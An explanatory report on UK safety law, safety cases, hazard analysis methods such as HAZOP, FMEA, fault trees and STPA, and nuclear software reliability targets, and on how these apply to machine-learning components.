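# Safety assurance of computer systems in the UK and its extension to machine learning components

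## UK safety law, the people who make the case, and learned components

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system that could injure or kill people is safe enough to use. In the UK, the duty holder must show this. The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, such as the operator of a reactor or oil platform, and it must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the system depends on a computer, engineers usually look for ways it could lead to harm, then write a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They have spent four decades developing methods for software that people write to a specification. Industry now wants to use components that learn their behaviour from data, but the methods are poorly suited to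 them.

### Goals in place of rules

Until 1974 British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular workplaces and hazards. In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review it. The committee reported in 1972 that the system was unfit for purpose, as the University of Portsmouth recounts in *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50*. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. Robens also argued that people had come to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies", and that every new rule gave them another reason to leave it to somebody else.

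The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 set goals instead. Sections 2 and 3 oblige employers to protect their employees, and anyone else their work might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A single new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), took over from the separate inspectorates. According to NEBOSH's *Reflections on 50 years of the Health and Safety at Work Act*, the change was based on the principle that those who create a risk must take responsibility for controlling it.

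The general duties do not list permitted or forbidden technologies, so a duty holder may propose a neural network as freely as a relay, provided it can defend the choice. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the defence is good enough.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test that HSE applies comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether the Board could reasonably have made a mine roof safe. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can meet the duty without taking the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Specialists describe a risk that meets this standard as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

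ALARP is deliberately weighted towards safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its cost. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. There is no formula for gross disproportion, but HSE records some rules of thumb from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

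HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious explosion. To value the removal of that risk, analysts multiply the number of people harmed by the value of preventing each harm, the yearly chance of an explosion, and the 25 years remaining.

| Harm from one explosion | People | Value of preventing each (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
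|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. This figure is based on old money values. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices. Updating only the fatal injury value raises the maximum to about £139,000.

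The yearly chance of the accident matters far more. In its introductory guide, HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. Yet the checklist's frequency and plant life give a spending ceiling of about £500,000 for that explosion, counting only deaths at 2003 values. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per year, the ceiling would be £5 million. Whoever supplies the frequency therefore largely determines the ceiling, and where a computer is meant to prevent the accident, the frequency depends on how often the computer fails.

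Most decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors first ask whether the duty holder follows relevant good practice, meaning the standards of control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. The duty holder cannot use a favourable calculation to justify departing from it unless the alternative is at least as effective. A new technology may have no such practice, and then the duty holder has to work from first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Learned components are close to that position. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a London safety consultancy, finds that good practice is hard to define for any given AI development, because the processes are often experimental and any definition may soon be out of date.

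The gross disproportion test is under challenge. In 2011 a judgment in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", a remark that Nail (2025) quotes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which had reviewed nuclear regulation for ministers, recommended asking only what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test to the Taskforce. The UK government replied in March 2026 that it would legislate to clarify proportionality, after consulting on options that do not reduce protection. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, with some clarifications of risk definitions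 more than 90 days late. A change to the test would affect much more than nuclear sites, because the 1974 Act covers nearly all work.

### Piper Alpha and the spread of the safety case

Under a goal-setting law, the duty holder needs a way to show that it has met the goal. The most dangerous installations came to use safety cases for this, and the Piper Alpha disaster did much to spread the practice. Explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. The disaster killed 167 people (165 of the 226 on board and two men on a rescue vessel), according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha*. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations, and in 1991 responsibility for offshore safety passed from the Department of Energy to HSE.

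Before Cullen's report, operators of major onshore chemical sites already had to submit something similar to a safety case. The report led to regulations in 1992 that made a safety case a condition of operating offshore. The operator of each installation had to show HSE that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in UK waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

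How much good this did is hard to establish. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found "a substantial reduction in risk", at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, so they are operators' calculations, not counts of accidents avoided. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave the main credit to Cullen's report. Managers broadly supported the idea of a safety case but complained of bureaucracy and paperwork.

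By 1998, military systems, railways and nuclear plants also needed explicit safety cases (Bishop and Bloomfield, *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, 1998). The Building Safety Act 2022 extended the requirement to high-rise housing. The complaint about paperwork has also persisted. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Taskforce wanted the safety case restored as a document for the duty holder's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

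### Who does the work, and who pays

Legal responsibility stays throughout with the duty holder, which on a nuclear site is the licensee. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, several of the 36 standard licence conditions refer to safety cases that the licensee must produce and implement. The licensee buys equipment from a supplier, who knows how the software was developed and holds most of the records. The regulator (HSE offshore, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, on nuclear sites) examines the case but does not write it, and can refuse to let the work proceed.

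The independent assessor sits between supplier and regulator and checks the finished system without relying on the supplier's word. UK nuclear practice formally requires this. Adelard describes a justification with two legs: production excellence, which demonstrates that the developers worked to a high standard, and independent confidence building measures, which are the independent checks of the finished system. The second leg is needed partly because a programmer who has misread a requirement will probably write tests that share the misreading, whereas an outsider might read it correctly.

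The other reason is money, since anyone whose employer is losing a lot of it during an assessment has a reason to find the software acceptable. Bishop and Bloomfield give the example of the computer-based protection system at the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and delayed the reactor's start-up at a cost of many millions of dollars in lost income.

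Most duty holders have too few specialists to do all this themselves, so they hire advisory firms. Adelard, now part of the security company NCC Group, is a well-documented example. On its news pages, Adelard describes helping the housing association Gentoo with a pilot safety case for a high-rise block, and working with the energy company EDF on static analysis (examining a program's code for faults without running it). Adelard and another consultancy, Osprey Consulting Services, won a contract to modernise the safety case for air traffic management on the Royal Navy's Queen Elizabeth-class aircraft carriers. Adelard also sells ASCE, a software tool for writing safety cases, and training courses, some of them on hazard studies (structured searches for the states of a system that can lead to harm).

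Regulators also hire outside firms. HSE had a company at Aberdeen University carry out its offshore surveys, partly because it expected managers to speak more frankly to a third party. ONR paid for Adelard's 2026 report on AI, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored work that Adelard contributed to.

Money therefore circulates among a fairly small group of organisations. The duty holder pays the supplier, the advisory firm and, in many cases, the independent assessor. ONR recovers its costs from the industry it regulates. Adelard's method for structuring safety cases grew out of research funded by the European Commission and then by the UK nuclear industry, whose members need the regulator to accept their own safety cases. These arrangements don't show that anyone would change their judgement for money, and they are hard to avoid in a field with few experts. But a firm that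 advises ONR on how to regulate AI and also works for companies that ONR regulates has an interest in what the rules require. Its report deserves attention for its reasoning, which others can check, and it does not bind ONR.

Outsourcing can leave a duty holder responsible for a safety argument that few of its own people can question. In HSE's offshore survey, numerical risk analysis was often the only part of the safety case that companies contracted out, mainly because they lacked the expertise or staff. Some managers also thought the analysis was so technical that it kept the workforce out of the process.

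### Random and systematic failure

Engineers distinguish failures by their cause. A random failure comes from physical deterioration or chance, as when a relay's contacts corrode and stick. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of thousands of relays. Fitting a second relay helps because the two are unlikely to stick at the same time.

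A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a protection program uses the difference between two clock readings to work out how fast pressure is rising, and the programmer forgot that the clock returns to zero at midnight. The calculation goes wrong every midnight in every copy of the program, so adding a second computer that runs the same code doesn't help.

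Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Conventional assurance therefore concentrates on preventing faults during development and on finding and removing any that remain. This assumes an engineer can read the design, see what each part is for and trace that purpose through to the code.

### Components that learn from examples

In supervised learning, developers produce a component from labelled examples. Suppose a site wants a camera system that stops a vehicle when a person steps in front of it. The developers collect thousands of photographs, and people label each one "person" or "no person". The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds photographs through the formula, compares each answer with the label and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developers then fix the numbers and try the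 model on a test set of labelled photographs kept out of training. If it gets 980 out of 1,000 right, they can expect it to be right about 98% of the time on photographs like those, but the test does not establish whether the site's camera will see similar scenes.

Adelard largely leaves out systems that continue to learn in use, because an assessor would have to show that every possible change in their behaviour was safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

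A fixed model's mistakes are systematic in principle, since the same photograph should produce the same mistake each time. But nobody can describe in advance which photographs will cause mistakes, and Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. The comparison with the relay is limited because a relay's failure rate depends on physical processes that change little from year to year, while a model's rate holds only as long as the scenes it processes resemble those in the test.

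Learned components are hard to assure with established practice because they have no complete written specification. The training data serve as the specification, so an assessor has nothing complete to check the behaviour against. An engineer also cannot trace a mistake to a line of code and correct only that mistake, because retraining can change the model's answer to any input. This weakens the evidence from both careful development and independent testing.

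## Finding the hazards of a computer system

Evidence about how engineers built and tested a system is only useful if they know which failures could hurt someone. They identify these failures through hazard analysis, in which they look for dangerous states of the system, called hazards. For example, a vessel being too hot for its walls is a hazard, the explosion that may follow is the harm, and a faulty thermometer is one possible cause.

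### The boundary, the model and the hazard log

The analysts first decide what belongs to the system. If they include only the computer, they may miss hazards that start outside it, such as a technician fitting its sensor badly. Including the whole site may make the analysis too large to finish. They then draw a model, usually a diagram of the parts and the information or commands that pass between them, and apply a method for finding hazards to each piece of it.

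A hazard log lists the hazards that have been found. Each entry describes a hazard, its possible causes and consequences, the controls (measures that prevent or limit the harm) and who is responsible for them. The log stays open for the life of the system, because design changes and incidents reveal new hazards.

In an Adelard report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) break down what a duty holder must show about a hazard analysis. The team needs sound criteria for judging risk, a suitable process and enough expertise, and its results must cover all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. The claim about scenarios is the hardest to support, because the hazard log doesn't show what the team has overlooked and nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

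The search methods are easiest to follow with a small example. Steam heats a vessel of chemicals, and a computer reads a thermometer on the vessel every second. If the temperature passes 150 °C, the computer sends a command to close a valve on the steam pipe.

### HAZOP

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began in the chemical industry in the 1960s. A team, typically of five or six people with different expertise, works through the design one element at a time. For each element, the team combines a property, such as the flow of liquid through a pipe in a chemical plant, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Each combination suggests a deviation from the designers' intent, and the team discusses its possible causes and consequences. In a computer system, the team usually examines properties of data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing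 Programmable Electronics* (1996) gave detailed guidance on applying HAZOP to such systems.

Three rows for the steam valve might look like this:

| Data flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature reading | No | The computer receives no reading | Broken cable | Close the valve if no reading arrives for three seconds |
| Temperature reading | Less | The reading is lower than the true temperature | The thermometer has come loose | Fit a second thermometer and close the valve if either passes 150 °C |
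| Close command | Late | The command arrives a minute after the temperature passes 150 °C | The computer is busy with another task | Give the temperature check priority |

The results depend heavily on the people who take part. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the results become doubtful if the boundary is vague or too wide, or if the team has too many or too few guide words. The number of deviations to discuss also grows quickly. Ten data flows with three properties each and eight guide words give 240.

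A more basic limit of HAZOP is that its users assume the system is safe when it does what its designers intended (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023, *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*). For example, if some of the chemicals become dangerous at 140 °C, the valve can close when its designers intended but too late to keep the system safe.

### Failure modes and effects analysis, and fault trees

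Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down the ways it could fail and trace the effect upwards to the whole system. A steam valve, for example, could stick open, stick shut or leak. Analysts then score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) scored 21 potential failures of a car's collision avoidance system on three scales of 1 to 5, including severity, and multiplied the three scores. A failure to switch from manual to automatic braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. An attacker posing as a measuring device also scored 5 for severity, but only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 overall, less than the 18 for a faulty radar or camera, which scored 3 for severity. A team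 that worked down the list by overall score would deal with the radar or camera before the attack, although the attack could do more harm.

FMEA suits hardware, whose failures engineers can list from experience. It is less informative about software. Sulaman and colleagues give a software defect as the cause in most rows of their FMEA table, which does little to help a programmer find the defect. Analysts using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations.

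Fault trees show how causes can combine to produce a harmful event. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. Analysts start from the harmful event and work backwards, joining causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur and an OR gate if any one is enough.

Suppose the site fits the second thermometer. Steam then keeps flowing into an overheated vessel if the valve sticks open, OR the program fails to send the command, OR thermometer A reads low AND thermometer B reads low. If the valve sticks once in every 1,000 demands and each thermometer reads low once in every 100, the thermometers together contribute 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The valve contributes ten times as much, so a third thermometer would barely reduce the overall risk.

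This multiplication is valid only if the thermometers fail independently, and they won't if the same technician has miscalibrated both. The tree also needs a probability of failure for the program, which is much harder to justify than one for a valve. Because analysts must name the harmful event before they begin, a fault tree is more useful for explaining known hazards than for finding new ones.

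### STPA

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004. She wanted to identify how accidents could happen when every part works but the parts interact badly, so STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, an operator or a manager, sends commands and receives feedback.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could cause them. They check each command for four problems: the controller does not give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For each unsafe control action, they record the controller, the type of problem, the command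 and the context. In an example from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), a computer gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Scenario that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not command the valve to close while the vessel is above 150 °C | The thermometer has come loose and reads low |
| Given when dangerous | The computer commands the valve to close while the vessel holds a chemical that sets as it cools and blocks the pressure-relief pipe | The temperature passes 150 °C and the program works as specified |
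| Too late | The computer commands the valve to close a minute after the vessel passes 150 °C | Another task delays the program |
| Stopped too soon | The computer stops holding the valve closed while the vessel is still too hot | Electrical noise makes one reading dip below 150 °C |

Nothing has failed in the second row. The analysts found the danger by asking when closing the valve would be unsafe, regardless of what the specification required. A HAZOP team might notice it too, but the guide words would not lead the team to it.

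STPA does not produce probabilities or rank the hazards. Sulaman and colleagues rated its search for causes as hard, partly because there can be many causes. Some nuclear engineers therefore put unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees.

### Which method finds more

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested three of the methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, split into three groups of seven. Each group applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group derived.

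| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA scored highest. Its users took longer, but that does not fully explain the lead, because they still reported about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA users. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each count by the total from all three methods, which is why the first column adds up to 100%. The column therefore shows how much each method produced relative to the others, not how much of the danger it found. The participants were also novices with two hours per task, so the results may not apply to professionals.

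Sulaman and colleagues used experienced people and found a much smaller difference. On the same collision avoidance system, FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22. Thirteen were common to both, out of 30 distinct hazards, so each method missed at least eight that the other found. One person carried out each analysis, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst. If the two searches were independent, their overlap would imply about 36 hazards in all (21 × 22 ÷ 13), including five or six that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because different analysts tend to find the same obvious hazards.

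Heikkilä and colleagues compared HAZOP with STPA on a planned fleet of driverless carriers that would move containers around a port among trucks and pedestrians. Separate teams of two and three researchers took similar amounts of time and found mostly similar scenarios. The comparison is based on the participants' experience rather than on counts. It gives a duty holder little reason to replace an established method with a new one. The braking study, however, gives a good reason to use both methods.

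### When nobody can state the intent

Each HAZOP guide word marks a deviation from intended behaviour. UK Ministry of Defence guidance on HAZOP for batch processes, including those under computer control, requires the team to have every step specified and the process state defined for each one, and a learned component cannot meet that requirement.

Suppose the site replaces the fixed limit of 150 °C with a model that learns from past plant records when to close the valve, so that it can act before the vessel overheats. Under the fixed limit, "late" meant some time after the temperature reached 150 °C. Now the valve should close when the vessel would otherwise overheat, but nobody can say when that is for every combination of readings, which is why the site uses a learned model instead of an ordinary program.

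The team can still list ways the output might be wrong, such as the model closing the valve needlessly or leaving it open too long. Adelard adds that learned components can be oversensitive to noise, so the valve might open and close repeatedly while conditions barely change. But the team cannot identify the readings that would cause these failures. FMEA cannot identify them either, because the thousands of numbers inside the model have no individual functions that could fail. A fault tree ends at "the model gives the wrong answer", with no causes listed below it.

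STPA carries over better to machine learning, because analysts judge a command by the state of the plant rather than by a specification. They can still describe a hazardous behaviour as clearly as they could for conventional software, for example "the model does not command the valve to close while the vessel is above its safe temperature". The last step, explaining why the model might behave that way, is difficult.

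According to Adelard, the opacity of a machine learning model undermines any claim that analysts have identified every hazard. The problem returns whenever developers retrain the model, so the team may have to repeat its hazard analysis as well as its tests.

### Including data and training in the system

Adelard recommends that analysts model the whole system of people, equipment and software whose behaviour the learned component influences before they study the component itself. It calls this the "AI-modulated system" and avoids the more common term "AI-enabled" because that implies a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated.

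The model includes the activities that shaped the component as well as the equipment around it. For the steam valve, it would cover the plant records, the engineers who chose which years to train on, any ready-made model they started from, and whoever checked the result. It would also cover the thermometers, the valve, the computers that run the component, and the operators who rely on it. Regulators and company policies are at the edges of the model.

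Adelard proposes four phases of work:

1. The analysts set the boundary and consult published problems with similar systems.
2. They build several models of the system, such as its architecture, its operators' tasks, its supply chain and the control relationships that STPA uses.
3. They challenge each model with guide words or other structured prompts. "More" and "less" still work on individual data flows, while a model of the operators' tasks calls for questions about, for example, misplaced trust.
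4. They decide whether the risks are acceptable and what should trigger a fresh analysis.

The wider boundary lets analysts record causes that they could not find by inspecting the finished model, such as a year of missing records. It also makes the study larger, and wide boundaries already cause trouble for HAZOP teams. Adelard's general diagram lists the elements but doesn't show how they affect each other, so each developer has to work out those effects for its own system.

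### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

Adelard borrows terms from medicine to organise what the analysts find. A cause is a weakness in the data, algorithm or software that remains after development and assurance. A pathology is the unwanted behaviour that results, such as systematic bias or data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. A symptom is something a person or another part of the system can observe.

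Suppose the plant records come only from winter. The cause is the missing summer data, and the pathology is a tendency to underestimate how quickly the vessel heats in warm weather. The symptom might be a series of late valve closures in July. Pathologies differ between kinds of model. An image classifier may consistently rely on the wrong feature of the image, but it cannot invent a paragraph of false text as a language model can.

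*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) shows how such a problem might appear in a hazard analysis. One sample entry lists model training as the source of the hazard and describes the hazard as a failure to identify or properly represent subpopulations in the data. Other fields cover the trigger, the people involved and the potential effects. The likelihood of a hazard is outside the paper's scope, so a duty holder would still need an accident frequency from elsewhere.

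Some pathologies are hard to notice because the wrong output looks plausible. An operator will notice if a model estimates the vessel's temperature at 900 °C, but an estimate of 130 °C looks normal even when the true temperature is 160 °C. The operator could discover the error only by comparing the estimate with an independent measurement, and the site may have bought the model because it had no other way to measure the temperature. Omissions are just as hard to spot. A camera system that misses a pedestrian reports "no person", as it would for an empty road.

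This is a problem for controls that rely on the system to report its own mistakes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software containing learned components, gives the example of a safety constraint that the system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. The system can give that warning only if something detects the fault, so designers use separate monitors.

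A strange output does not always mean that the system is faulty. Adelard notes that learned systems sometimes reach their goal by an unexpected route, so an operator who sees only the first few steps may intervene unnecessarily.

### Guide words and trials for learned components

A HAZOP team analysing a learned component would want a tested list of guide words that point to the component's typical pathologies. Adelard lists this as research still to be done and calls for "a broad base" of pathologies and related guide words to support the analysis it recommends.

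Researchers had already begun adapting the methods. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) gave HAZOP a layered structure, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extended STPA into a method called DeepSTPA. The 2023 paper describes STPA as "arguably more effective" for complex systems of this kind, but it was written by researchers who were developing their own version of STPA.

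The trials from 2025 and 2026 are mainly demonstrations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applied a table of possible causes, derived from STPA, to an imaginary AI agent that monitors chat messages for bomb threats for an intelligence agency. The analysts worked through the controller, sensors, actuators and controlled process, and found that many of the table's general rows applied. This is evidence that people can use the table on a system with a learned component, but it does not show that they would find the failures that matter, because an imaginary system has no record of real failures to check against.

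*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies pilot STPA alongside their current techniques and track its cost. It also suggests using the resulting scenarios to check a safety case for gaps. For the most advanced general-purpose models, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should look for in the first place.

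*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a new set of guide words: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". In its exercise, a person spends 90 minutes applying them without automated help, looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case) that nobody has yet recorded. The exercise is meant to test how well decision-makers understand a system, so it does not test the guide words themselves.

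In another exercise from the same paper, someone plants two or three substantial errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. Researchers could help fill the gap in the evidence by planting known faults in a learned component in the same way and measuring what fraction each method finds. The student experiment and the braking and container studies could not measure this fraction, because nobody knew how many hazards there were to find.

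## Reliability targets and evidence for conventional software

Once analysts know which failures could hurt someone, the duty holder must decide how often each failure may happen and then show that the equipment is reliable enough. A new program has no failure records like those for valves and relays, so UK practice pairs a numerical target with evidence about how the software was built and checked.

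### From an accident frequency to a target

The calculation of a reliability target starts from an accident frequency that the duty holder can defend. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, describes an upper level of risk above which a plant may not operate. The ALARP duty still applies below that level, so meeting the target is not enough on its own.

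Many protective functions act only when something goes wrong. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the chance that the function fails when called upon is its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. If every failure leads to an accident, then:

accidents per year = demands per year × pfd

Take the steam valve again, with invented figures. The vessel passes 150 °C once every two years, a separate pressure-relief valve prevents an explosion in 99 cases out of 100, and the site will tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years. The relief valve multiplies the left side below by 0.01:

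0.5 × 0.01 × pfd = 0.00001, so pfd = 0.002

The shut-off function is therefore allowed to fail on one demand in 500, including failures of the thermometers, the steam valve and the program. In the earlier fault tree, the valve stuck once in 1,000 demands and the two thermometers both read low once in 10,000. Together these use 0.0011 of the 0.002 allowed, leaving 0.0009 for the program, or about one failure in 1,100 demands. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend organising the whole safety case this way, with engineers starting from an accident rate and deriving requirements for each subsystem, then for its hardware and software separately.

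A mistake in the early figures can make the later ones worthless. If the vessel overheats five times a year instead of once every two years, the whole function needs a pfd of 0.0002. The steam valve alone has a pfd five times that, so the function would miss the target even if the program never failed.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics, sorts targets into four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions called on only occasionally, the bands are:

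| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | One failure in 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | One failure in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | One failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | One failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The steam shut-off function, at 0.002, falls in SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses failures per hour instead.

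A SIL also sets the methods that developers should use, because testing alone rarely reveals faults that cause such infrequent failures. Stroud, in slides for Adelard, gives the example of a SIL 2 system in continuous operation, which should fail dangerously no more than about once in a million hours, or roughly once a century. Developers therefore have to avoid introducing faults that appear this rarely, or find them by studying the program.

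The methods become more demanding as the stakes rise. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, divides systems into three classes, with class 1 the most important to nuclear safety. Testers should run every line of code at least once in any class. In classes 1 and 2 they should also test every branch, meaning each outcome of each decision. In class 1 they should also consider every path, meaning each sequence of branches. A program with ten yes-or-no decisions in a row has 20 branches but 1,024 paths, so considering every path can add a great deal of work.

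### Production excellence and independent checks

Production excellence, the first of the two legs in UK nuclear practice, covers the supplier's work from initial specification to commissioned system. ONR expects the supplier to follow accepted standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who took no part in the specification or design should check the finished system against its specification. Testing continues with the plant itself after installation, and for a class 1 reactor system this might last 12 months before active commissioning.

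Few suppliers have done everything that a standard requires, especially if they developed a product for general industrial use and a nuclear duty holder later wants to buy it. The duty holder then has to identify each gap and address it with a compensating activity. If the supplier kept poor records of its code reviews, for example, the duty holder might commission a new review of the code.

The second leg consists of independent confidence building measures. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. Kuball (2024) presents the approach of the reactor operator EDF Energy, in which the first leg is an assessment of the manufacturer's processes against IEC 61508. For the second leg, the operator or its agent selects from a list of measures that includes commissioning tests, records of prior use, reviews of the supplier's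 tools, static analysis and black-box testing, in which testers look only at inputs and outputs.

Most of the evidence for important software comes from two of these measures, static analysis and statistical testing. For static analysis, ONR may accept a design review for class 3, adds an analysis of how control and data flow through the program for class 2, and expects formal inspections and a search for run-time errors for class 1. In statistical testing, the team runs the system on randomly chosen demands that occur in the same proportions as in real operation, and infers a pfd from the results.

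The duty holder can't count one piece of evidence towards both legs. If it ran a static analysis tool to compensate for the supplier's weak code reviews, then presented the results again as an independent measure, neither leg would reveal the types of fault that the tool could not detect. Littlewood and colleagues compare separate legs to diverse safety equipment, which is useful only if no single cause defeats all of it.

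ONR allows a technique to be used twice, provided the two uses are sufficiently different. For example, the duty holder could repeat the static analysis with another tool. If a supplier has already done statistical testing for the first leg, inspectors should not expect the duty holder to repeat it, but should expect an independent assessment of whether the tests were adequate.

If one leg is strong, ONR may ask less of the other, but both have to be sound. Nuclear regulators from several countries agree that assessment cannot rest on testing the end product alone, according to the summary of their common position that ONR publishes. If independent checkers find a significant number of faults, the duty holder has to correct them, go back to the production process to establish whether similar errors occurred elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

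### How much anyone may claim

Without a case of this kind, ONR gives a computer very little credit. Its inspectors generally limit the claim to a pfd of about 0.3, which assumes that the system fails on three demands in ten. With a good two-legged case, the duty holder can claim more:

| Class | Methods ONR initially expects | pfd ONR initially accepts | Best pfd with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
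| 3 | SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For each row, ONR initially accepts only the weakest figure in the SIL's band. To claim 0.01 for a class 3 system, a duty holder might have to apply the full range of SIL 1 methods rigorously and add some SIL 2 methods.

The limit for any single computer-based safety system, in the bottom row, is one failure in 10,000 demands. ONR says current techniques cannot justify a lower figure once inspectors take account of complexity and other factors. The limit dates from 1991, when the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, judged that it was not practicable to demonstrate a claim of one in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of mathematical proof, which lacked tools strong enough for industrial use at the time. ONR may accept a lower figure if software engineering improves,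 and its guide is due for review in December 2026.

Testing time also limits the reliability that can be shown. Showing a pfd of 0.0001 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and the equipment built to test the Sizewell B reactor's protection software needed about five minutes for each test. Running them one after another would take about 160 days. Showing a pfd of 0.00001 with the same confidence would take more than four years.

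A duty holder might try to avoid the limit by combining several computers. ONR warns inspectors about cases that claim a small reduction in risk for each of many minor systems, because the same software fault might affect more than one of them. The duty holder should claim no better than about 0.1 for all such systems together in any one accident sequence.

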